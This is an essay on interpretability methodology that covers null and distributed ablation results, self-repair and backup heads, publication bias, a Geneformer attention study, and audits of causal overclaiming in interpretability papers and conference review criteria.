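Suppose a model's logit difference on a task is 3.0, and a researcher decides in advance that a change of less than 0.3 is too small to matter. Ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.05. If the standard error is 0.30, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from −0.44 to 0.54. The researcher has not detected an effect, but the head could still account for almost a fifth of the logit difference. If the standard error is 0.10, the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.21, which is entirely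 within ±0.3, so the researcher can say that the effect is negligible.

This procedure is an equivalence test made up of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of 0.3 or more and the other to rule out a gain of 0.3 or more. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, used it because even a trivial effect would have been statistically significant with more than 11,000 paired trials.

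Researchers who have not fixed a margin can report the smallest one their data support, which is the size of the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. In the more precise version of the example, that is about 0.21. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects without showing that smaller ones are unimportant. It reports one of its own replications as inconclusive rather than null because the bound, 0.427, was too wide.

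An equivalence test can also seem more precise than it is if the samples are related. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) set a margin of 0.4 standard deviations before the experiment, and its interval, from −0.334 to 0.139, fell within that margin. But the 195 probes came from only 75 prompts, and the paper acknowledges that the result is no longer comfortably within the margin when samples are counted by prompt.

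The claim that a computation is distributed is a positive claim, so it needs evidence that many components matter together. A researcher who ablates each of a model's 144 attention heads separately and sees no change has shown only that no single head is necessary for the task. The task might depend on two interchangeable heads, on fifty heads that each contribute a little, or on the MLP layers, which the experiment did not ablate.

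### Why a null ablation is ambiguous

An invented example shows how much a researcher can miss by removing one component at a time.

| Removed | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | – |
| A | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Removing component A or B alone lowers the score by 0.3, so each seems to account for a tenth of it. If their effects added up, removing both would lower the score by 0.6, but the actual drop is 2.6. Once A is gone, removing B lowers the score by 2.3.

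The figures fit at least two mechanisms. One is redundancy, in which A and B both supply the same information to a later component that needs only one copy. The other is self-repair, in which each does little until the other is removed. Neither would make the computation distributed in the usual sense, because two components perform most of it. The researcher should also remove other pairs of similar size and depth, since a large disturbance anywhere might cause a similar collapse.

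*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, the self-repair in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit. Ablating the three name mover heads reduced the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, but ablating them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement made on one component at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing a known set of primary components, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the A and B example, B's effect grows by 2.0.

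They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so chance is 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. They also tested whether the backups respond to the loss of the name movers specifically or to damage in general. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the size of the disturbance. Removing those sets gave an average AUC of 0.40.

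This control is well designed, but the method requires the researcher to name the primary components first. It can therefore complete a circuit that is already partly known, but it cannot start a search in which every head looks dispensable. A high AUC can also overstate how well a method finds rare items. Only eight of the 141 candidates were backups, and the method's average precision, which depends more on the top-ranked candidates, was 0.557.

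*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for backups in four models by removing a circuit's connections and repeating the search on what remained. The new circuits had almost no faithfulness, which is evidence against a second compact circuit of the same kind. The paper points out that this result does not exclude a much larger backup, or one that a search with a different objective would find.

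An ablation can also fail because it uses the wrong units. Suppose a signal lies along one direction in activation space that draws equally on 100 neurons. Ablating one neuron lowers the score from 3.0 to 2.97, while ablating the direction removes the whole signal. The computation is distributed across neurons but localised in a direction, so a paper that calls it distributed has to name the units. Lin and Liu use the term "causal locality" for the premise that a few neurons or a small subspace hold the relevant information. They cite a study that ablated single neurons in GPT-2 XL without stating this assumption.

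Sometimes a result is null because the intervention was too weak. Replacing an activation with an average changes little if the activation was already close to that average. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) proposes comparing an ablation with other perturbations of the same size at the same place. This comparison also helps interpret null results. A null result provides little information about the component if random changes of that size also do no harm, but more if they do considerable harm.

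### Self-repair and standing counterweights

Self-repair occurs in more than one circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, the amount it adds to the correct word's logit without going through later components. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is ablated and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Many late heads showed such repair across several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

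Part of the repair required no other component to take over. Transformers rescale the residual stream before computing the logits, dividing it by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the logit as

change = (r − 1) × logit + r × (change in direct effect)

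where r is the old scale divided by the new one. Take a logit of 10, a head with a direct effect of 0.5, and a ratio of 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. Rescaling has hidden almost 40 per cent of the head's contribution. They estimate that it accounts for possibly 30 per cent of self-repair, and attribute another part to a small number of neurons that normally oppose the head's output.

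Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "counterweights" explain most of what looks like repair. In their account, these are later components that always counteract an earlier one, in proportion to its signal. When a researcher deletes the earlier component, the opposition disappears too, so the score falls less than expected even though nothing has switched on to compensate.

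To test this, the team varied the strength of the signal instead of deleting it. Four models from different families judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one detail, and in each model one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The team set these core neurons to a series of values, or doses. A dose of +1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint between the true and false versions, and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. A later component's contribution then follows

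contribution = own + γ × dose

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons and γ is fixed. With own = 0.5 and γ = −2, the component lowers the correct verdict's score by 1.5 at the normal dose and raises it by 0.5 at dose 0. A researcher who had seen only these two points might well conclude that the component had come to the rescue.

A backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat over the first part of the dose range and then rise, whereas a counterweight should follow a straight line. The team fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the results at the half doses. The predictions explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. Of 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit,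 seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the linear pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

The dose scale also exposes a problem with standard ablations. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 2 for a true statement and 6 for the false version. Replacing the activation with the average, 4, removes the signal because 4 is the midpoint. Setting it to zero for the true statement moves it further from 6. This is a dose of +2, which doubles the signal the researcher meant to delete. Ahmad and colleagues point out that in zero, mean and resample ablation (which borrows a value from another prompt), each prompt's dose depends on the data and isn't chosen by the researcher.

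The evidence is strong for the true-or-false task, where the line correctly predicted results at new doses, but weaker for a general theory of self-repair. The team selected components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and measured them at a single word. Rushing and Nanda got their noisy results on ordinary text, where most prompts have no natural opposite. The two studies also disagree about rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the changes they checked to it, but their intervention swaps one signal for another, so it doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deletion does.

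Gong and colleagues describe the backups in GPT-2 small as dormant, whereas Ahmad and colleagues think the coupling is active all along. Testing several doses can distinguish between the two explanations.

### The argument that these findings are harder to publish

Some researchers suspect that the published record makes neural networks look more localised than they are. The argument has four premises:

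- Many behaviours are distributed, and many reasonable guesses about components are wrong, so careful research should often produce null or distributed findings.
- Researchers write up fewer of these findings, which take more controls to establish and make a less striking story.
- Reviewers accept fewer of those that researchers do submit, because a null has so many possible explanations.
- Readers treat the published findings as representative of all the behaviours that researchers have studied.

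Suppose, for illustration, that researchers study 100 behaviours, of which 30 are localised and 70 distributed, and that half of the localised findings are published but only a tenth of the distributed ones. The published findings would then include 15 localised and 7 distributed. About 68 per cent of them would be localised, compared with 30 per cent of the behaviours studied.

The same published totals can arise without biased reviewers. If researchers submit all 30 localised findings but only 14 of the distributed ones, and reviewers accept half of each, the totals are again 15 and 7. Readers cannot tell from the published record which of these happened, and measuring only the acceptance rate would miss the bias in the second case.

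There is little direct evidence about interpretability. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, set up a special track in 2026 for reproducing established results. Its *Call for Papers* describes work that shows a finding to be limited to particular models or datasets as "typically challenging to publish". The organisers know the field well, but this is their judgement and they give no figures. They are also writing about reproductions, which need not produce null results.

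In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind released results that they "didn't consider a good fit for turning into a paper". The main result was that SAE classifiers failed on unfamiliar data. The team had built these classifiers to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by new jailbreaks, and had reasoned that a classifier with only a few SAE features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

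In one study, researchers trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts to a Gemma 2 model and tested them on 3,850 others, drawn from different datasets and disguised with different jailbreaks. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect on both sets. A classifier using one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

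The SAEs did reveal accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which the team then removed. This may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned those differences.

The post is consistent with the idea that authors hold back negative results, but it doesn't establish why the work wasn't published as a paper. It gathers several loosely related pieces of work, which would have been awkward to combine in a paper whatever the results. The findings also weren't lost, since they became public and changed the team's plans.

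The clearest counterexample, on the same method, is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni and colleagues, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025. It tested SAE-based classifiers in conditions that should have favoured them, such as scarce or mislabelled data, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. A critique of subspace patching by Makelov and colleagues had appeared at another leading conference a year earlier. Reviewers will therefore accept some negative findings about a popular method, but accepted papers alone don't show how many similar ones were rejected.

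Estimating that would require acceptance rates for null and positive interpretability papers, and a search found no such measurements. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that ICLR accepted between 26 and 33 per cent of all submissions each year from 2017 to 2025. ICLR also makes rejected papers and their reviews public, as *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) explains. Researchers could therefore classify the interpretability submissions by their main result and compare the decisions, though they would miss studies that were never submitted.

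Evidence from other fields makes some selection for positive results plausible. *Reproducibility* (2025) states that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, but gives no figure. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a closer case, a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid dynamics. In the review, 93 per cent of the articles claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79 per cent of those claims relied on weak baselines.

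The largest comparison comes from political science. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to classify about 100,000 articles. Among those that relied on statistics, fewer than 2 per cent reported only null findings in their abstracts, and over 90 per cent highlighted a significant finding. The team estimates that significant results are ten to a hundred times more likely to be published than null results.

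Briggs and colleagues cannot separate the effect of authors' choices from that of reviewers' decisions. They cite a study of survey experiments in which null results went unpublished largely because nobody wrote them up, and another in which peer review barely changed the distribution of results. If interpretability works the same way, most of the selection happens before submission. But the numbers from these studies can't be applied to interpretability, because many of its papers do not rely on a significance test and their authors can release results as posts.

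One reply is that reviewers are right to be harder on nulls, because a null result on an implausible hypothesis is easy to produce. Anyone can pick an attention head at random, guess that it handles French verbs, and report that it does not. Suppose an experiment detects a real effect 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is none. A null would lower the probability of an implausible hypothesis from 5 per cent to 0.6 per cent, which would hardly change anyone's mind, but it would lower the probability of a plausible one from 70 per cent to 20 per cent.

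This is a good reason to reject many null results, but not to reject nulls in general. It also helps explain why the SAE papers attracted attention, since many researchers had expected the method to work. Smith and colleagues write that "no individual negative result is a strong update", because nobody yet knows which tasks suit SAEs. They were concerned because several teams had reported negative results and few had found clear successes, a pattern readers can notice only if the individual results are public.

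The reply also does not apply to well-supported findings that a computation is distributed, which make a positive claim and take considerable work to establish. Nearly all the evidence about publication concerns null results and reproductions, so the claim that these findings are disadvantaged in the same way is a conjecture. The claim that most behaviours are distributed is also a conjecture, and without an estimate of the share that are, nobody can tell how far the published record departs from it.

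### Testing a strong null: attention in a single-cell model

A convincing null result combines several safeguards. A positive control shows that the method can detect a known effect. Using different kinds of intervention makes it less likely that the result comes from one faulty technique. Matched random controls show the effect of equal damage elsewhere in the model. Ablating components together tests for redundancy, and an equivalence bound sets a limit on how large an effect could remain.

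Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, attempted nearly all of these in a study of Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of 30 million cells. Geneformer reads each cell as a list of genes ranked by activity. Biologists have interpreted strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Other studies had relied on this interpretation, so a null result would be informative.

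The main test used experiments that each turned down one of 280 genes in a line of leukaemia cells. Attention in layer 13 had an AUC of 0.704 for predicting which other genes would respond, and a simple correlation between the genes' activity had an AUC of 0.703. On a smaller set of 151 experiments, the amount by which a gene's activity varies between cells scored 0.881, although it contains no information about pairs of genes.

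Kendiukhov then measured what attention adds to such simple features. Three of them together scored 0.895, and adding attention changed the score by −0.0004 (95 per cent interval from −0.001 to 0.000). In retinal cells the change was +0.0001. The result also held for a non-linear classifier and for genes left out of training.

This is the strongest part of the study because it gives a tight bound on a clearly defined quantity. The paper also reports that 559,720 gene pairs provide over 99 per cent power to detect a gain of 0.005. This overstates the precision because the pairs come from only 280 experiments and are not independent. Attention in the later layers identified known regulatory pairs better than chance, so the null result shows only that this information added nothing to the prediction task.

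The causal evidence is less secure. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well each recovered known regulatory pairs, ablated the top-ranked heads together, and compared the result with that of ablating random heads. The table gives the drop in AUC from 0.704.

| Heads ablated | Highest-ranked heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 (p = 0.94) | 0.0029 (p = 0.009) |
| 20 | 0.0003 (p = 0.60) | 0.0071 (p < 10⁻⁸) |
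| 50 | 0.0021 (p = 0.10) | 0.0002 (p = 0.35) |

The random results are too erratic to support the paper's conclusion that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. Removing 20 random heads did clear damage, but removing 50 did almost none, so the outcome probably depends on which heads were drawn. Comparing the "regulatory" heads with hundreds of random sets, matched by layer, would show whether they are unusual.

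Kendiukhov also replaced attention patterns with uniform ones and switched off blocks of neurons. Ablating every head in layer 14, the neurons in layer 15, or the neurons in layers 13 to 15 changed the AUC by exactly 0.0000, which is suspiciously clean.

These interventions may have come too late to affect the score. The baseline of 0.704 is the AUC of the attention in layer 13, which the model computes before it reaches any of the ablated parts. If the ablation experiments took their score from that layer, the three results had to be zero regardless of what the components do. Switching off the neurons in layer 8, an earlier layer, did lower the AUC by about 0.005. The same problem may affect the highest-ranked heads, because the regulatory signal is strongest in the later layers.

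The study checked that its interventions had an effect inside the model. Altering the attention patterns of the highest-ranked heads changed the final output 23 times as much as doing the same to random heads. But heads near the end of a network can change the output strongly without affecting layer 13. Such a check has to measure the change where the score comes from.

These doubts matter most for the paper's claim that the ablations reveal "distributed redundancy". Removing up to 50 heads together had no significant effect. Showing redundancy would require finding a larger or different set of heads whose joint removal causes a loss that removing each head separately does not, as with A and B in the earlier example. The results are equally consistent with the heads playing no part in the score.

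Kendiukhov concedes that the study has no decisive positive control, so the negative results could be due to the tests rather than the model. In a separate analysis based on correlations between genes, the tests detected known targets for seven of 18 regulatory genes, which is some evidence that they can detect real links. Simulations with known links are less helpful, because Kendiukhov built the simulated attention by adding noise to the true network, which assumes that attention contains the links. A better control would train a small model on simulated cells and check whether the same ablations find the heads that use the links.

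## Audits of the causal claims in published papers

By using the phrase "distributed redundancy", Kendiukhov claimed more than the underlying ablations had shown. In 2026, two groups tried to measure how often interpretability papers overstate their causal evidence. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of published claims with the methods behind them. Lin and Liu checked whether papers state the assumptions their causal conclusions depend on.

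### Wording compared with method

The audit by Joshi and colleagues, released in February, covers 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026. The audit gives each claim two scores on the causal ladder, which runs from correlation (1) through intervention (2) to counterfactuals (3). One score is for the strongest evidence the method can provide, and the other is for the claim as worded.

| Rung | Typical methods | Typical wording |
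|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probing, recording which features are active | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2 | Ablation, patching, steering | "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3 | Necessity tests, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

The gap is the wording's rung minus the method's rung, or zero if the wording is weaker than the evidence supports. Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a model's twelfth layer with 92 per cent accuracy. The gap is zero if the author writes that sentiment "is decodable from" that layer, and two if the author writes that the model "encodes" sentiment there.

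Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 had a gap (53.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 44 to 63). The gap was one rung in 76 cases (41.1 per cent), typically because the evidence came from activation patching but the claim was of a complete mechanism. It was two rungs in the other 23 (12.4 per cent), as in the sentiment example.

| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
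|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 64% |
| Knowledge localisation | 3 | 50% |
| Other | 19 | 47% |
| Evaluation or benchmark | 5 | 45% |
| Applied | 7 | 35% |

Circuit papers rank worst partly because of their usual wording. Patching is a rung-2 method and "the circuit" is a rung-3 term, so describing a patching result as "the circuit" is enough to create a gap between the claim and the method. Three of the five groups contain seven papers or fewer, so their order means little.

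Authors overstated 53.3 per cent of claims in abstracts and 52.9 per cent elsewhere, even though abstracts leave little space for qualifications. Joshi and colleagues interpret the similar rates as a sign of a field-wide convention. But only 51 claims came from outside abstracts, so the comparison could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points.

### How much the rate depends on the annotator

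Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, extracted and scored the claims using a codebook with worked examples. People wrote the definitions and reviewed the reasoning behind the examples. The team checked 43 claims against the original papers and found that 84 per cent needed no correction.

Seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then scored all 186 claims independently. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They had decided beforehand that it should exceed 0.6. It was 0.66 for the methods but 0.56 for the wording. All seven models put the wording on the same rung for 34 per cent of claims. Even full agreement would not show that the scores are right, because the models learned from much of the same text and could make the same mistakes.

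The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 per cent with DeepSeek V3 to 66 per cent with Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 itself found gaps in only 42 per cent of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt instead of in an interactive session with human oversight. The published interval does not account for this disagreement. It covers only the variation expected from drawing different papers, assuming every score is correct, and the 50 papers were not a random sample. "Roughly half" is therefore a reasonable summary of one annotator's reading of these papers, but a poor estimate of the rate across the field.

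The scoring rules also ignore qualifications. "May encode" gets the same score as "encodes", and if a paper's abstract uses the phrase "the circuit", a later note that other circuits may exist doesn't change the score. When the team removed 12 gaps that depended only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47 per cent.

Joshi and colleagues say that nobody should cite the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured how a reader could misunderstand a claim and did not test whether the claim was true.

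### What "encodes" means

Many of the gaps depend on how a few verbs are classified, and Joshi and colleagues classify "encodes" inconsistently. In their codebook, they put it on the third rung. When they discuss probing, they treat it as a claim that the model uses the information, which they say an intervention could settle. In their checklist for authors, they list "X encodes Y" as an association, and by that standard the sentiment probe has no gap.

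Other researchers do use such words to mean only that information is present. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines encoding as a statistical dependence between a representation and a property, and treats decodability and use as separate matters. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) contrasts "encoded" with "used". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes information that is "merely represented" from information that later computations use.

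The broadest evidence comes from *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. It found three senses of "representation": a state that carries information, one that carries it in a useful or usable form, and one that the system actually uses. It describes the first sense as "fairly common" in machine learning.

Neuroscientists often use "representation" to mean more than the presence of information. According to *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), the term also implies that other brain regions read the information and that it affects behaviour. Interpretability took much of its vocabulary from neuroscience, so readers can reasonably understand a claim that a model represents something in either way.

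The difference between information that a probe can decode and information that a model uses matters to anyone who wants to act on a finding. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. Probes read the count accurately from the final layer's activations for the objects, but patching those activations did not change the answer. An engineer who read that the final layer "encodes the count" might try to fix a miscount there, which would have no effect. In the middle layers, patching the corresponding activations did change the answer, although probes recovered little information about the count.

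If all 23 two-rung gaps were shorthand, removing them would lower the audit's rate from 53.5 to 41 per cent. Some one-rung gaps would disappear too, because patching studies also use "encodes". "The circuit" may also be shorthand for the circuit that the researchers found. The objection therefore weakens the audit as a measure of overclaiming, but the wording is still ambiguous. Authors could avoid most of this ambiguity by writing "is decodable from" or "a circuit".

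### Whether necessity is a counterfactual claim

Joshi and colleagues define necessity by what would have happened on a specific prompt, so they record a one-rung gap when authors ablate a component and call it necessary.

Other researchers use "necessary" to describe an average effect. Lan and colleagues would establish necessity by removing each component of a circuit separately and measuring the change over a dataset. Wang and colleagues say their minimality test, which also uses averages, evaluates whether each part of the indirect-object circuit is "actually necessary". Under these definitions, an ablation provides exactly the evidence needed to support a claim of necessity.

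Even under the stricter definition, the gap is smaller than the scoring suggests, because rerunning a prompt with the component ablated shows whether the component affects the model's output on that prompt.

The codebook lists ablation as a rung-2 method and necessity tests as a rung-3 method, although a necessity test is usually an ablation. The same experiment could therefore receive a gap of one or zero, depending on which label the annotator chose. The audit does not report how many of the 76 one-rung gaps involve necessity, so readers cannot calculate the effect on the total from the published figures.

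Mueller, who later co-wrote the audit, argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that counterfactual tests miss causes when several are each sufficient for the effect, as with two redundant attention heads.

Some of the codebook's other rung-3 wording, such as "performs", describes what a component does. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from whether the component matters, and recommend interventions whose results would differ depending on which rival account is correct. Wang and colleagues ran such a comparison on the heads that detect a repeated name. They suspected that these heads pass the position of the name's first occurrence to the S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from that position.

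They first replaced the detecting heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the position signal was different. This produced at least 88 per cent of the fall in logit difference that came from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. They then used outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position, which produced less than 8 per cent of that fall. Both experiments are on the second rung, but together they are good evidence about what the heads contribute. A score based only on the highest rung gives no credit for such combinations.

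### Strong wording and replicated findings

Strong wording can accompany sound results. One of the five papers Joshi and colleagues used to calibrate the annotators describes "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, and several groups have independently replicated its findings. Hu and colleagues cite work in which circuits implemented much the same algorithm across training, tasks and model sizes, even when their components changed.

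This is a good reason not to equate a gap with an error. But replication supports only the claim that the repeated experiment tests. If ten teams patch the same head and get the same effect, they have shown that the effect is real, but they have not looked for a second head that could do the same job. The work on stable algorithms also supports claims about the algorithm better than claims about particular heads.

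The annotators also recorded whether each claim had been replicated, so the audit could have provided direct evidence on this point. Joshi and colleagues do not report whether claims with a gap fared worse in replication, and they describe an analysis script in which that comparison is commented out.

### Looking for identification assumptions

Lin and Liu published their audit in May as part of an argument for a disclosure protocol. One coder examined ten papers, chosen to cover several kinds of method, and recorded evidence from the abstract and main text. Two other people then coded 30 papers using the same four questions. The last column gives their raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

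| Question | Ten papers | Agreement on 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim, and does it give a basis? | 2 explicit without a basis, 8 implicit | 80%, kappa 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all | 57%, kappa 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could prove it wrong? | 0 yes, 3 partly, 7 no | 77%, kappa 0.52 |
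| Does a validation metric stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 77%, kappa 0.43 |

The last question concerns what Lin and Liu call validation metric substitution, which means reporting a good score as support for a causal claim without stating the other assumptions the claim depends on. The missing assumptions vary by method.

| Method | Metric | Assumptions | Why the metric does not test them |
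|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Effect of the patch | The components cover all causal pathways; the patch activates no dormant ones; the score reflects the property of interest | The effect may come through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Sparse autoencoders | Change in behaviour when a feature is activated | The features are the model's own units; they cannot be split further; each has one meaning; together they cover everything causally relevant | A feature can affect behaviour even if a different set of features would describe the model equally well |
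| Causal abstraction | Accuracy on interchange interventions | The network and the algorithm correspond under intervention; the search finds genuine alignments | The search may have learned a spurious alignment |
| Probing with ablation | Effect of the ablation | The information is in a few neurons or a small subspace; the ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects the concept | A null effect may mean that the information is distributed |

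Lin and Liu cite a 2025 experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Features from either SAE might steer the model successfully, so steering alone cannot show that either set contains the model's own units.

The line between metrics and assumptions is less clear than the table suggests. Lin and Liu count completeness as a validation metric, but the completeness test for the indirect-object circuit directly checks whether the circuit omits a pathway. A paper that reports this score has tested one of its assumptions, whether or not it uses that term.

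### What the 30-paper audit can establish

According to Lin and Liu, none of the 30 papers contains a dedicated section on identification assumptions. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. Abstracts do not have sections, so the coders would very probably have found none even if all 30 papers had included such a section. Lin and Liu acknowledge that this was not a full-text audit, but they still describe the result as their robust finding. One of them also checked 20 of the papers and found no such section, but this adds no evidence because the check also used only abstracts.

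The abstracts also don't show how common metric substitution is, because an author may report a score in the abstract and discuss the assumptions in the methods section. Metric substitution was counted in 19 of 30 papers when the more lenient coder decided disagreements, and in 26 when the harsher coder did. The lower count included all six papers on SAEs but only two of seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching illusions have made authors in that area more careful, though with so few papers the difference could have other causes.

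Agreement was worst on the question at the centre of the audit. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be. For the statement of assumptions, the coders agreed on 57 per cent of papers when chance alone would have given about 42 per cent:

(0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26

A later recoding by another person agreed with the settled labels barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.08). Lin and Liu argue that this strengthens their case, since clearly stated assumptions would have been easy to recognise. The low agreement could equally come from a fault in the coding rules, because the coders disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counts as partial disclosure.

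The evidence about full texts therefore comes from ten papers coded by one person. None of the ten had a dedicated section, but even if they had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with up to 26 per cent of all papers having one. Lin and Liu make no claim about prevalence, and their main argument does not need one, because a causal conclusion depends on its assumptions regardless of how many authors state them.

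### The audited papers and their descriptions

Lin and Liu misdescribe at least three of the ten papers. They write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 attention heads, but the circuit has 26 and the search covered every head in the model. They also fault Wang and colleagues for never engaging with Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways, but the circuit paper came out a year before that critique. Wang and colleagues did address a closely related problem by reporting the backup heads and the large gaps that their greedy search found. It is hard to see why Lin and Liu record no test that could have proved the paper wrong.

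Lin and Liu use Huang and colleagues as their example of researchers who ablated single neurons in GPT-2 XL and assumed that neurons were the right units. Huang and colleagues instead replaced a neuron's value with its value on another input, for instance to see whether a neuron labelled "years" affects how the model completes "The year after 2023 is". They were testing labels from an earlier project in which GPT-4 had explained 300,000 neurons. They found little or no causal effect even for the most confident explanations, and ended by asking whether neurons are appropriate units.

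The third case is *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's first SAE study. Lin and Liu say it studied GPT-2 and assumed that features cannot be divided further. The study used a small one-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues said they were "agnostic" about whether models are really composed of features, and they reported that features split into more specific ones in larger SAEs.

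The audit lists the neuron study and the SAE study as making no explicit statement about their assumptions. If their discussions of units count as partial statements, the number of papers with no statement falls from four to two. If the search for gaps in the indirect-object circuit counts as a partial test, the number with at least a partial test rises from three to four. Either way, no paper has a section dedicated to its assumptions, but a paper can test an important assumption without one, as Wang and colleagues did.

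## How conferences, workshops and reviewers judge interpretability papers

A missing assumption or test does little harm if a reviewer notices it before publication. But two of the largest machine learning conferences, ICML and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), do not tell their reviewers what evidence a mechanistic claim needs. Neither does *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), the journal that published Sharkey and colleagues' survey of open problems. All three ask whether a paper's evidence supports its claims. That question covers causal claims, but reviewers can answer it for them only if they know how interpretability experiments can mislead.

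### What the general criteria require

ICML (2026) asks reviewers to check whether a paper's experiments test its hypotheses and whether its claims follow from the results. By that standard, a reviewer should object to a paper that claims to have found "the refusal mechanism" after altering a single direction. But the instructions are not specific to interpretability, and a reviewer may accept the claim if they don't know that patching cannot show that a mechanism is unique.

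Authors who submit to NeurIPS also complete its *Paper Checklist* (2026), under which the main claims should match the results, including how far the results are likely to generalise. Researchers who tested a circuit on 15 sentence templates should therefore not claim to have explained how the model handles every sentence of that type. This rule limits a claim's scope but not its rung on the causal ladder, since a claim about 15 templates can still assert that the circuit is the only one that produces the behaviour.

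ICML's scoring may discourage authors from toning down a claim. Reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality separately, then recommend a decision on a six-point scale. They are supposed to judge soundness separately from impact, but the overall recommendation combines the two. A 5 ("accept") requires high impact on one area of AI or at least moderate impact on several. An author who replaces "this is the refusal mechanism" with "altering this direction changes refusal on these prompts" makes a better-supported but smaller claim, which could raise the paper's soundness score and lower its significance score. However, ICML does tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations.

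TMLR largely avoids this trade-off. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers' most important task is to judge whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims. They must answer yes or no and explain why. If the evidence falls short, authors can run more experiments or reduce the claim, so the refusal paper could meet this criterion with a change of wording. Reviewers also judge whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, and should assume so if they are unsure. The journal doesn't require a new method, and reviewers cannot reject a paper merely because they consider it insignificant.

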